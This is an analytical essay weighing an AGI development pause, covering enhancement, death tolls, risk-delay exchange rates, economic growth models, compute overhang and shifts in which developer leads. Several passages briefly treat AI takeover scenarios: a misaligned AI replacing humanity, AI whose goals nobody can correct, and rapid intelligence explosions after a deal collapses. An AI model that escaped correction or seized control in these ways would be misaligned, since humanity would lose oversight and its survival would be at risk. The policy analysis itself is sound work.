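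Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he rejects confident forecasts that it will. He argues that current AI owes most of its ability to copying what people have already worked out, and that faster coding won't do much for the most important research. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic counts against him, though METR measured only well-specified tasks. He also points out that even with a 10 percent yearly risk of ruin, a rescue in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the total chance of ruin by about one percentage point. That calculation assumes the rescue would succeed, and nearly all the benefit comes in worlds where AGI takes more than 40 years.

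### Would enhanced people build AGI sooner?

Enhanced people might also work on making AI more capable. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons why extra intelligence might help this work more than it helps alignment. Capabilities researchers can test ideas quickly, combine them and work on many at once, while alignment researchers often have to understand one obstacle before they can see the next. Capabilities work also pays better. A brilliant theorist might advance capabilities without large training runs, which is one more reason for a long pause to restrict research as well as chips.

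In the model, ruin is certain without the plan, so enhancement can't do net harm. We can still use the model to estimate how much a side effect would matter. Suppose enhanced people double the yearly chance of AGI from 5 to 10 percent once they reach adulthood. If the method is ten years away, the plan's chance of finishing in time drops from 8.1 to 3.2 percent.

Benson-Tilsen still expects the benefits to be larger. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that making humanity less intelligent surely wouldn't reduce the danger, and that today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one. He also expects more intelligent people to see the danger more clearly, and alignment to benefit most from careful thought because it allows no second try. McAleese agrees that alignment would benefit most, since developers can build AGI by trial and error. The argument about today's level is weaker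 than it looks, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them.

Ethical and political resistance could delay enhancement by decades. A child can't consent to it, and critics see a return of eugenics, the movement that tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. One critic adds that the known genetic effects are small and that hundreds of them combined may not add up safely. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents should decide without pressure from the state, and that the technology should be cheap enough for everyone. If doctors wait 20 years to see how a first, cautiously modified generation turns out, the plan's chance of finishing in time drops from 8.1 to 2.9 percent. Governments might also disagree about enhancement, which would make it harder for them to cooperate on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares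 suggest postponing that debate until after a shutdown, which people can support whatever they think of enhancement.

### Who pays for it

Very little philanthropic money goes to enhancement as a response to AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund included a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" in its 2026 grants, with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. It planned to give $2–4 million in this round, about a tenth of its total for the year, and to announce its recommendations by the end of November. Benson-Tilsen is one of the round's recommenders, though he doesn't have the final say. His project raised about $106,500 on the funding site Manifund over roughly ten months from early 2025, including one donation of $75,000.

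Even $4 million is only 2 percent of the low end of his guess, which runs from $200 million to $1 billion. If spending the larger sum brought the method forward by ten years, each year gained would cost $20–100 million. For the purpose of having enhanced humans before AGI, getting the method a year sooner is worth as much as delaying AGI by a year, so a donor could compare this price with that of a pause. The price is uncertain because the total is a guess and the ten years are an assumption. Unlike a pause, faster enhancement doesn't postpone AGI's benefits, but it also gives today's alignment researchers and legislators no extra time.

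## Benefits postponed and lives lost

Many people now alive would die before the end of a halt long enough for enhanced children to grow up and solve alignment. Even in a single year, about 62 million people die. How much these deaths count against delay depends on how many of them AGI would have prevented, and on how much weight the living get compared with everyone who might live later.

### The break-even sum

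Let *d* be the share of people who die in a year, *p* the chance that launching AGI now kills everyone, and *r* the amount by which a year's wait lowers that chance. Assume for the moment that a successful AGI ends all other deaths at once. If the launch happens now, a living person survives with probability 1 − *p*. If it happens in a year, the person has to survive the year as well as the launch, with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *r*). The two are equal when

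$$r = \frac{d\,(1-p)}{1-d}.$$

If *d* is 0.75 percent and *p* is close to zero, *r* has to be about 0.75 percentage points, as before. The required *r* is smaller when the risk *p* is higher, because AGI would have saved the people who die during the delay only if the launch had gone well. It is 0.68 points at a risk of 10 percent, 0.38 at 50 percent and 0.08 at 90 percent.

The assumption that AGI ends all deaths matters much more. If AGI prevented a quarter of them, the bar for a nearly safe launch would be 0.19 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected rapid progress to avert 1.1 million deaths in 2050. If AGI prevented only that many each year, the bar would be 0.013 points.

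Cures also take time to reach patients, but this lag mostly doesn't reduce the number of lives lost by delaying AGI. Suppose that treatments reach everyone ten years after AGI. A one-year delay then pushes them back to year eleven, so they come too late for the people who die between years ten and eleven. That is still a full year's deaths, only a decade later. The lag strengthens the case for delay only if something else happens during those ten years, such as ordinary medicine finding some of the same cures.

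Counting deaths can also give strange answers. One reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly agreed with the book, then calculated the effect of a ten-year pause that cuts the risk from 10 to 5 percent. At 60 million deaths a year, the pause would lose 600 million lives and save 400 million in expectation, so the reader couldn't support it. Somebody else raised the case of a pause that left the risk unchanged and only postponed a certain extinction by ten years. By the same method, that pause would cause 600 million extra deaths and have no benefit, although nearly everyone alive would get ten more years.

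Counting years of life avoids this. Suppose a year's delay does nothing for safety. If the launch was going to fail, everyone gains a year, which is worth *p* years per person on average. If it was going to succeed, the people who die waiting lose the *E* extra years that AGI would have given them. The delay is still worthwhile if

$$E < \frac{p}{d\,(1-p)},$$

which is 15 years at a risk of 10 percent, 33 years at 20 percent and 133 years at 50 percent. So if AGI would add only a decade to people's lives, a stubborn 10 percent risk is reason enough to keep waiting. Very long lives reverse the answer, which is why so much depends on whether AGI would cure ageing or just some diseases.

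### Competing exchange rates

People who agree on the death toll can still disagree about how much extra existential risk they would accept to get AGI a year sooner. In a debate on this question in the comments under *Winning the power to lose* (Grace, 2025), three participants gave rates that differ by a factor of 500. The guess that risk would halve in five years comes from the same debate.

Matthew Barnett, a critic of pausing, suspected that common-sense values imply a rate closer to 1 percentage point than to 0.1. Greenblatt put his own rate at 0.1 all things considered, and at 0.002 if the only harm from delay is that people die in the meantime. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought society would endorse a rate closer to 0.01.

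The table's last column gives, for each rate, the number of years in which risk falls by at least as much as the rate requires. It assumes that risk starts at 10 percent and halves every five years.

| Points of risk per year of delay | Whose rate | What lies behind it | Length of pause worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barnett, for common sense | People care mostly about the living | 2 years |
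| 0.75 | Break-even sum | Each death prevented counts the same | 4 to 5 years |
| 0.1 | Greenblatt, everything considered | The world may become less careful while it waits | 19 years |
| 0.01 | Habryka, for society | No government would knowingly gamble with extinction for speed | 36 years |
| 0.002 | Greenblatt, deaths only | Humanity's long-term future matters far more | 47 years |

Greenblatt's two rates differ because one includes the risk of shocks during a delay. He was imagining a United States that already takes the danger seriously, and he put the chance of a shock such as a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic at about 1 percent a year. AGI might then arrive under worse government. If such a shock raised the risk from AI by ten percentage points, a 1 percent yearly chance of one would add 0.1 points of risk for each year of waiting. Habryka first called 0.1 very aggressive, but agreed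 that it made sense once he understood that it included these shocks. When shocks are left out and risk is weighed only against a year of benefits, Greenblatt is the more cautious of the two.

Greenblatt and Barnett disagree about what people value. Barnett looked at behaviour, noting that societies spend enormous sums on health care and almost nothing on preventing extinction, run up public debt, and have fewer children. Greenblatt replied that people also spend very little on research against ageing, so the same method suggests that they don't much mind dying old. He thought they care instead that their children get to grow up and live normal lives. He arrived at a rate of about 0.1 percent by roughly halving the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, which is 0.25 percent. Barnett answered that much of medicine fights ageing without being described that way, as campaigns against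 smoking do, and Greenblatt partly agreed.

Behaviour is an awkward guide to how people weigh extinction risk against delaying AGI. Habryka would be extremely surprised if any government accepted a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AGI a year earlier. Greenblatt pointed out that governments already live with large nuclear risks that they could reduce at some cost. He also suspected that people would refuse to add 0.1 percentage points of risk to get AGI earlier, but would also refuse to wait a year to remove the same amount of risk.

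In a separate discussion, one participant objected that consistently applying a rate of 1 point a year would probably destroy humanity within a century. A 1 percent chance of extinction every year does add up to a 63 percent chance over 100 years. But, as another participant replied, AGI arrives only once, and there may be no similar gambles afterwards. This second participant thought that even at this rate, a delay of about ten years before vastly superhuman AI would probably make sense, but saw only about a 7 percent chance that the world would do as much as the rate justifies.

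The table supports that view. If safety research halves the risk in five years, everyone in the debate should want at least a two-year pause. Barnett doesn't, mainly because he doubts that delay reduces the risk by more than a tiny amount. If a year of waiting removed only 0.05 points, the case for delay would depend on the choice of rate. The delay would be worthwhile at Habryka's rate, but not at Barnett's or by the break-even sum.

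### Astronomical waste

All of these rates are enormous by the standard of Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". The essay begins with what looks like an argument for moving as fast as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at a time once all the stars were settled, so every second of delay forfeits more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

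But extinction forfeits all of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years uses up at most about 1 percent of the time available. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of the whole future, so it is worth a delay of over ten million years. That is a rate of 0.0000001 percentage points per year of delay, 20,000 times lower than Greenblatt's lowest figure.

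The essay already contained the opposing view. Bostrom wrote that for someone who counts only existing people, extinction cuts perhaps 40 years from each life, which is terrible but comparable to other great disasters. If those people might also live to enjoy the riches of space, speed matters as well as safety, because the technology must arrive before they die. Bostrom develops this argument in detail in his 2026 models.

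One reply rejects the essay's way of counting, because if more than 10²³ possible people each have real moral weight, the eight billion alive today count for almost nothing. Some defenders of faster AI find any theory with that result unacceptable, and one said he would reject it even if he thought the risk from AI was higher. But their objection is to ignoring the living, and it can be met without ignoring everyone else. Under Greenblatt's lowest rate, for example, the future has a great deal of weight, and a large enough benefit to the living can still justify a small risk.

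Another reply keeps the utilitarian counting but includes AI minds in it. If a misaligned AI replaced humanity, it might fill the galaxies with conscious minds of its own, whose lives would count too. On this view, the usual case for delay tacitly relies on a preference for humans, or on the belief that such minds would have no experiences or would suffer. But the objection works only if the two futures are almost equally good. Even if the AI's future were 99 percent as valuable as ours, preventing one percentage point of takeover risk would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years.

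A more damaging reply is that the ten million years assume humanity will be safe for an extremely long time once it survives AGI. If it still faced a 1 percent chance of extinction every century, its expected future would be about 10,000 years, and reducing the risk from AGI by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only 100 years. With a 20 percent chance every century, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about four and a half years. These delays imply rates of 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points a year, the first of which matches Habryka's. The astronomical figure therefore depends on both a big universe and a short period of danger followed by lasting safety. Many people hope an aligned superintelligence would bring that safety, but nobody has shown that it would.

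### Jones's growth model

AGI might bring faster economic growth as well as longer lives. Economists have asked how much existential risk would be worth taking for that growth, and their answers depend mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones set out the problem in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). The working paper behind it, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), starts with a simple case in which society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, society should keep the AI running as long as

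$$\delta\,v \le g.$$

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is around $40,000, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because another purchase matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. The parameter γ determines how fast *v* rises. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, but when γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling.

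Jones supposes that the AI produces 10 percent growth a year, a deliberately generous figure, and carries a 1 percent yearly risk, a number he says is made up. Society should stop using the AI when *v* reaches 10. With γ = 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk reaches 33 percent. With γ = 2, it takes four and a half years, during which consumption grows 57 percent and the total risk reaches 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should never switch the AI on for either value of γ.

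In a richer version, the danger comes all at once, and the choice is between using the AI permanently and never using it. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
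| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Once well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of losing everything, but longer life can justify a much larger one. Jones adds a 1 percent discount rate to the 1 percent death rate, so the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of today's well-being. Halving mortality raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. This increase of a third justifies up to a one-in-four chance of losing everything, whatever happens to consumption. In an interview with SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, Jones called this jump in tolerable risk the surprise of the paper.

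These are limits for using AI at all. A society below the limit might still do better to wait, as Jones says, because waiting could make the AI safer. His assumptions also imply how much safer a delay must make the AI to be worthwhile. If the AI is almost perfectly safe, postponing 10 percent growth by a year must reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points with γ = 1 and 0.2 points with γ = 2. If the AI would also halve mortality, the figure for γ = 2 rises to 0.66, so most of the loss from delay comes from forgoing longer lives, unless people value extra wealth very highly.

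Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'*, a follow-up to Jones's paper of the same title, adds a six-month pause to the simple model. It changes growth with AI to 30 percent and assumes the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause improves welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. In the best case, it gains 3.27 percent of the value of the future. In most of the others it loses a little, because six months of work lowers the yearly risk by at most 0.1 percentage points.

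Houlden also lets society choose how long to pause. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only when the risk fell quickly and society was patient or valued extra consumption highly. These results included a 5-year pause that cut the yearly risk to 0.6 percent and a 13-year pause that cut it to 0.27 percent. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing is also worthwhile in some other cases.

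### A much stricter answer

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a far more cautious conclusion. It assumes that growth can explode only if AI takes over the main decisions from people, who would otherwise slow everything down. The AI might then be misaligned from the start, or become dangerous decades later because nobody can correct its goals any more. In the baseline case, growth jumps from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent, and the parameter corresponding to Jones's γ is 1.5.

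A planner acting for humanity would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain eventually, the planner would accept the AI only if people had at least 196 years before it. The planner would never accept a danger that kept growing with consumption. The results again depend heavily on γ. The tolerable immediate risk is 45 percent when γ is 1 and about 0.001 percent when γ is 2.

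The gap between 0.28 percent and Jones's figures comes largely from a choice of scale. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the level at which life has no value, and their results fit a starting point of about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 1.5, people today would then already have 99.5 percent of the greatest possible well-being, so even explosive growth could add almost nothing. That starting point would also make a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times for Jones. With Jones's value of 6 and everything else unchanged, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28 to about 16 percent.

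This change weakens their case for spending on safety much less. For γ = 1, they calculate that avoiding a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year. Using Jones's value of life lowers that only to about 80 percent. The calculation assumes a world that AI has made extremely rich, which makes the sacrifice easier. Still, the result suggests that a society that refuses to slow down has good reason to spend far more on safety than it does.

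### Who bears the cost

A delay would affect people unevenly, which a global average obscures. Americans in their thirties have a 0.25 percent chance of dying within the year, so they would break even if a year's delay lowered the risk by about 0.25 percentage points. An 80-year-old has a roughly 5 percent chance of dying within the year, so the risk would have to fall by about 5 points.

One supporter of a pause thought that pausing for a year at the moment of AGI would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points, enough to make the pause worthwhile even for an elderly relative with cancer. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a ten-point reduction improves the overall chance of survival for anyone whose chance of dying during that year is below about 17 percent. Many cancer patients have a higher chance of dying than that. A sceptic replied that he put the entire risk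 at not much more than 10 percent, so almost nothing could lower it by ten points.

Jones points out that poor people would reasonably accept bigger gambles to escape poverty, because extra consumption is worth so much to them. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption to an American with average consumption, but only 2.5 to somebody who consumes half as much. At a 2 percent yearly extinction risk and 10 percent growth, the average American would never switch the AI on, while the poorer person would run it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent. Extinction would kill them both, so neither can have their preferred level of risk without imposing it on the other.

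The poor might not receive the benefits promptly. Tuberculosis and malaria kill mostly in poor countries, although effective drugs for both already exist. Those patients lack money, clinics and reliable supplies, and an AGI that discovers new drugs won't necessarily provide any of these. If AGI made the world rich enough to pay for them, a delay would do these patients great harm. But richer countries could pay for much of this care now, without AGI.

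Opponents of a pause argue that it would gravely harm people, because a government that stops companies from developing a cure is like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating. Their critics answer that the disease, not the government, kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to discoveries that scientists haven't yet made. We don't normally hold researchers who retire early responsible for the deaths their next discovery would have prevented. Whether a pause harms people or only fails to save them affects who carries the burden of proof, but a government deciding for everyone should count the deaths either way, since their number is the same.

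### What a pause could keep

A pause need not postpone every benefit. Both Plan A and the full shutdown in the same scenario leave existing models in use, and those models can keep helping with drug design, diagnosis and medical research. If the AI allowed during a pause could prevent half the deaths that AGI would have prevented, the break-even bar for a nearly safe launch would fall from 0.75 to 0.38 points. In a longer slowdown, closely supervised systems at about the level of top human experts might do even more.

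Nobody has a good estimate of that share. One critic of the AI race noted that the industry spends about $200 billion a year on research, while biomedical research on longevity gets far less than $10 billion, and proposed moving the money to longevity research. Habryka, who wants AI to slow down, doubted that this would do as much for longevity as AGI would, because humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand.

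Bostrom accepts that progress against ageing would justify a slower pace. In his example, people confidently expect that a treatment will arrive within five years and cut age-related decline by 90 percent. Waiting 50 years for a safer AGI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does today.

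## Hardware and algorithms that pile up during a pause

If a pause leaves existing models in use, companies still have a reason to buy chips. During a three-year halt to the largest training runs, chip factories would keep running, data centres would keep growing, and researchers would keep having ideas that they couldn't try at full scale. When the pause ended, a company could use all of these chips and ideas at once, and its next model might make several years' progress in a few months. This build-up, called an overhang, could cancel part or all of the delay.

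### How big the jump could be

The jump depends on what keeps growing during the pause. If the computing power available for the largest training run would have grown fourfold a year, and data centres keep expanding at that pace, the jump after three years is 4³, or 64-fold. If investment stops as well, the only growth is in how much computation a dollar buys. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At the faster end of that range, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, or 1.4³ = 2.7 times as much after three years.

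The fourfold rate is a round number, but data on OpenAI suggest a similar rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares the company's computing power for research and training with METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's computing power grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year or 35-fold in three years.

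A participant in an online discussion of overhang calculated a 64-fold gain differently. One Nvidia graphics card was four times as good as its predecessor at running AI models, so after three more generations a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much performance. But Nvidia releases consumer cards about two years apart, so the gain over three years would be eightfold, assuming every generation improves as much as that one did.

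Whether the true figure is nearer 64 or 2.7 depends largely on whether a pause reduces demand for chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Much of that spending is a bet on better models, and a pause that investors expected to last would remove the reason for it. But companies also need chips to serve their current users, and that demand could keep growing for years.

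Governments could limit chip production too. *We're not ready*, a contribution to the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes an ideal global pause that stops investment in both more capable AI and the production of more hardware for it. Hardly any hardware would then pile up. Some people would go further and dismantle the most advanced chip factories and their equipment. One objection is that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips might be dangerous if the world had got rid of its data centres, whereas it would otherwise be a minor player.

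### Whether ideas need large experiments

Better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with less computation. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies effective computing power by about 3.5 each year. Three years at that rate would accumulate a 43-fold gain. Combined with 64 times the hardware, that could give the next model about 2,700 times the effective computing power.

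The algorithmic part of this builds up only if researchers can keep making progress during the pause. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, they need computing power for experiments. Let *A* be the factor by which algorithms stretch computing power and *E* the computing power spent on experiments. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where β is larger if good ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ is larger if extra experiments help more. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of *E*. Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of algorithms, and the time horizon also grows half as fast.

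In the model, if companies keep experimenting but can't add chips, algorithms improve by the same absolute amount each year instead of compounding. After three years they are 4.8 times as good as at the start, rather than 43 times. This assumes that λ and β are both 1, which fits the similar growth rates of algorithms and of OpenAI's computing power. But if the pause covers only the largest training runs, and the chips available for experiments keep multiplying, algorithms still become 43 times as good.

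Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computation. As predicted, the time horizon rose with training computation along roughly the same slope throughout. This supports the assumed link between computation and ability, but it doesn't test whether new ideas require experiments.

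Researchers at MIT have found more direct evidence that the benefit of a better algorithm can depend on the scale of training. They measured how much computation the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves compared with an older design called the LSTM. The saving was 6.3-fold in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Researchers who can do only small runs might therefore overlook the ideas that would help most in large ones. They might also adopt bad ideas, since some changes improve small models but make large ones worse. But once large runs resume, a good idea found in small runs could bring a much bigger gain than the tests suggested.

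AI labour is the main reason to doubt that algorithmic progress will stop when computing power stops growing. The basic model treats experimental computing power as the only input, which rules out AIs doing research and speeding up progress by thinking harder about the same experiments. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the company's recent speedup to AI, which is hard to reconcile with this model.

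An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues adds labour to the equation. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, the chips for experiments stay fixed, and the AI workforce grows 3.5-fold a year. With λ and β still at 1, algorithms become about 12 times as good in three years. Far more ideas could therefore accumulate during a pause that lets companies use existing models for capabilities research than during one that forbids it.

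### Overhang in other technologies

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 AI Impacts study, examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a steady trend was halted by an outside cause and then rapidly caught up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war turned factories to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years but never quite returned to the old trend.

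Optical cables showed a clearer pattern of pause and catch-up, but the cause was technical, because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation would work. Nuclear power is a counterexample. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Even enthusiasts hope only that lifting those rules now would make reactors ten times cheaper, whereas they should become about a million times cheaper if overhang worked as people fear.

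A later comment on the study looked at the great powers' navies, which treaties limited between the world wars. It reported that total tonnage seems to show overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. The approach of war would have sped up shipbuilding even without the treaties.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the next year under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the suspension. Investors may also lose interest in a banned technology, and students may choose other careers. Rebuilding a skilled workforce after a ban ends takes longer than restoring funding, which can return quickly.

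The comparison with AI is imperfect, however. One reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies advance through research on them, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. That would make AI more prone to overhang than the historical cases. Demand makes it less prone, because AI companies are among the chip industry's biggest customers, whereas jet engines kept improving because record-breaking cars were a negligible part of their market. The historical cases are a good reason not to expect a full catch-up by default, but they don't rule one out.

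### Could a pause backfire?

In the 2023 debate, opponents of a pause argued that it could make AI more dangerous. They thought safety depends more on how gradually abilities rise than on the total time before AGI, because researchers and institutions learn most from advanced systems that are only slightly better than the last ones. A pause would give them extra time with weak models and then rush them through the strong ones. One contributor added that governments might foresee a sudden jump in abilities after the pause and keep extending the pause, which would make the jump larger.

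Defenders of a pause answered that the jump in capability afterwards would probably be small. Companies in 2023 could already have afforded far bigger training runs than they were doing, so something other than the price of chips was holding them back. This argument is weaker now that spending on data centres is a noticeable share of the American economy. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, then better chips alone add little capability during a pause, and the size of the jump depends mainly on whether research continues.

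*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause less helpful than it looks from the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful. Opponents of a pause often conflate the two, but the claim of harm needs much more support. Even if AI catches up completely after a pause, it is never more capable than it would have been by the same date without one. Any harm has to come from the speed of the catch-up, or from a change in who is developing AI when it happens.

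A government could also release the overhang slowly by capping the size of training runs and raising the cap each year, rather than lifting the ban all at once. If the cap rises fourfold a year, the largest runs grow only as fast as they did before the ban. But the unused chips are still there, and a developer who ignores the cap can use all of them.

### The stockpile in Plan A

Plan A, the ten-year slowdown that the AI Futures Project recommends, would deliberately build up a stockpile of chips. It calls for AI to improve mostly through more chips rather than better algorithms. With enough computing power, developers can use large models that reason in readable words, instead of smaller, more efficient ones that reason in numbers people can't follow. Chips are also easier to count and destroy than algorithms.

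Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks this makes the deal dangerous if it fails. He calculates from the scenario's growth rates that the world's computing power would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He cites the project's estimate that ten times as much computing power would speed up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, an intelligence explosion being a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. An explosion that would have lasted a year would then take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040. A cheater could also use every published algorithm that the deal had banned, and more countries would have enough chips to try.

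Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted the danger in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare but guessed at a smaller speedup, threefold for each tenfold increase in computing power. The same explosion would then take about six weeks in 2033 and four and a half days in 2040. Even that may be too fast, because some experiments take a week however many chips are available, as a reader of Forethought's post objected. If a tenth of the year's work can't go any faster, the explosion lasts at least five weeks.

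The proposed fail-safe against the stockpile is to fit new data centres with kill switches that both the American and the Chinese government could use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Kokotajlo expects that if the deal broke down, the owners would wreck their chips rather than surrender them, leaving both countries with roughly the computing power they had when the deal began. He considers this risky, but less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres inside the two countries.

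Davidson doubts that the fail-safe would work. Inspectors might need days to notice cheating, and by then the cheater could have copied its best models to a safe place. The other government would also have to decide to trigger the fail-safe, knowing that it would lose its own new data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then could make up most of the economy. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because by Davidson's figures the destruction would reduce its computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth.

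Davidson would rather start by freezing chip production and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments can build more chips later if they regret the freeze, but they would have to destroy a huge stockpile if they regretted building it. However, better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and he is not sure which approach is safer. His argument is weakest for people who think the default path is almost certain to end in disaster, since a faster explosion can't make their odds much worse. For someone who puts the default risk at 10 percent, the harm from the stockpile could outweigh the benefit of the deal.

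### How much of the delay is left

AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities. Either AI catches up completely after a pause, or progress merely resumes at its old rate, and the truth is "somewhere in the middle". The growth rates above can narrow that down. Let *G* be the normal yearly growth in effective computing power and *J* the jump stored up during a pause of *T* years. The jump is worth ln *J* / ln *G* years of normal progress, so the share of the pause that the catch-up cancels is

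$$s = \frac{\ln J}{T \ln G}.$$

With chips growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, *G* is 14. The table applies this to a three-year pause and assumes that companies restart with their pre-pause budgets, except where chip purchases continue throughout.

| What continues during the pause | Stored jump | Share of the pause lost | Delay left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and research; only the largest runs stop | 2,700-fold | 100% | none |
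| Chip purchases, but no capabilities research | 64-fold | 53% | 1.4 years |
| Falling chip prices, and research by a growing AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips | 33-fold | 44% | 1.7 years |
| Falling chip prices, and research on a fixed stock of chips | 13-fold | 32% | 2.0 years |
| Falling chip prices only | 2.7-fold | 13% | 2.6 years |
| Nothing | none | 0% | 3 years |

The percentages are only as accurate as the growth rates used to calculate them, and they don't account for the chance that investors and researchers leave. If those people were slow to return, the delay could be longer than the pause.

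Overhang also matters less when AGI is close. If AGI is *D* years away when the pause begins, the catch-up can cancel at most *D* years of the delay, because only *D* years of progress remain. The delay is therefore the larger of (1 − *s*)*T* and *T* − *D*. Even with a complete catch-up, a three-year pause delays AGI by two years if AGI is one year away when the pause begins, but not at all if AGI is five years away.

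For safety work, the years that the catch-up removes may be worth more than the years that the pause adds, since researchers would have spent them with better models. Suppose a year of research on unchanging models is worth a fraction *v* of a normal year. As long as AGI is far enough away for the whole jump to count, the pause is worth

$$(v - s)\,T$$

normal years of safety work. If *v* is one half, stopping only the largest runs for three years sets safety back by a year and a half, so the opponents in the 2023 debate would be right about that kind of pause. Banning capabilities research while chips pile up roughly breaks even, and a pause in which only chip prices improve gains 1.1 years. But if researchers learn more from a model that stays the same than from a succession of new ones, *v* is above 1, and even a pause followed by a complete catch-up leaves them ahead.

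## Who leads after a slowdown

A rule that binds only some developers lets the others gain ground. It can delay AGI by little more than the bound developers' lead over the most advanced unbound one. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stops for a year while its closest rival keeps working. The rival reaches AGI only six months later than the leader would have, and then decides whether to deploy it. Slowing to half speed instead of stopping doesn't raise this limit, because the rival still overtakes the leader once the leader has lost six months of progress.

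### What a change of leader costs

Let *p*_A be the risk of an existential catastrophe if the current leader deploys AGI, and *p*_B the risk if the rival does. Let *r* be the amount by which the extra time lowers the risk, and *c* the probability that the restraint makes the lead change hands. The overall fall in risk is

$$r - c\,(p_B - p_A).$$

The second term is one part of the added risk *a* in the net value of a delay.

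Suppose a six-month pause binds every American company when the closest foreign rival is seven months behind. The risk is 10 percent with an American leader and 15 percent with the rival in the lead, safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk a year, and the rival has a 5 percent chance of getting ahead despite its lag. The extra time lowers the risk by 0.51 percentage points and the possible change of leader adds 0.25, for a net reduction of about a quarter of a point. That is a little less than the 0.34 points needed to offset the deaths during the six-month pause, if AGI would have prevented them all.

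Suppose one company with a two-month lead pauses alone for six months. AGI arrives two months later than it otherwise would, which lowers the risk by 0.17 percentage points. If the company has a 90 percent chance of losing its lead, and the next company's risk is 12 percent instead of 10, the change of leader adds 1.8 points. The pause therefore raises the risk by about 1.6 points, even though the two companies are almost equally careful.

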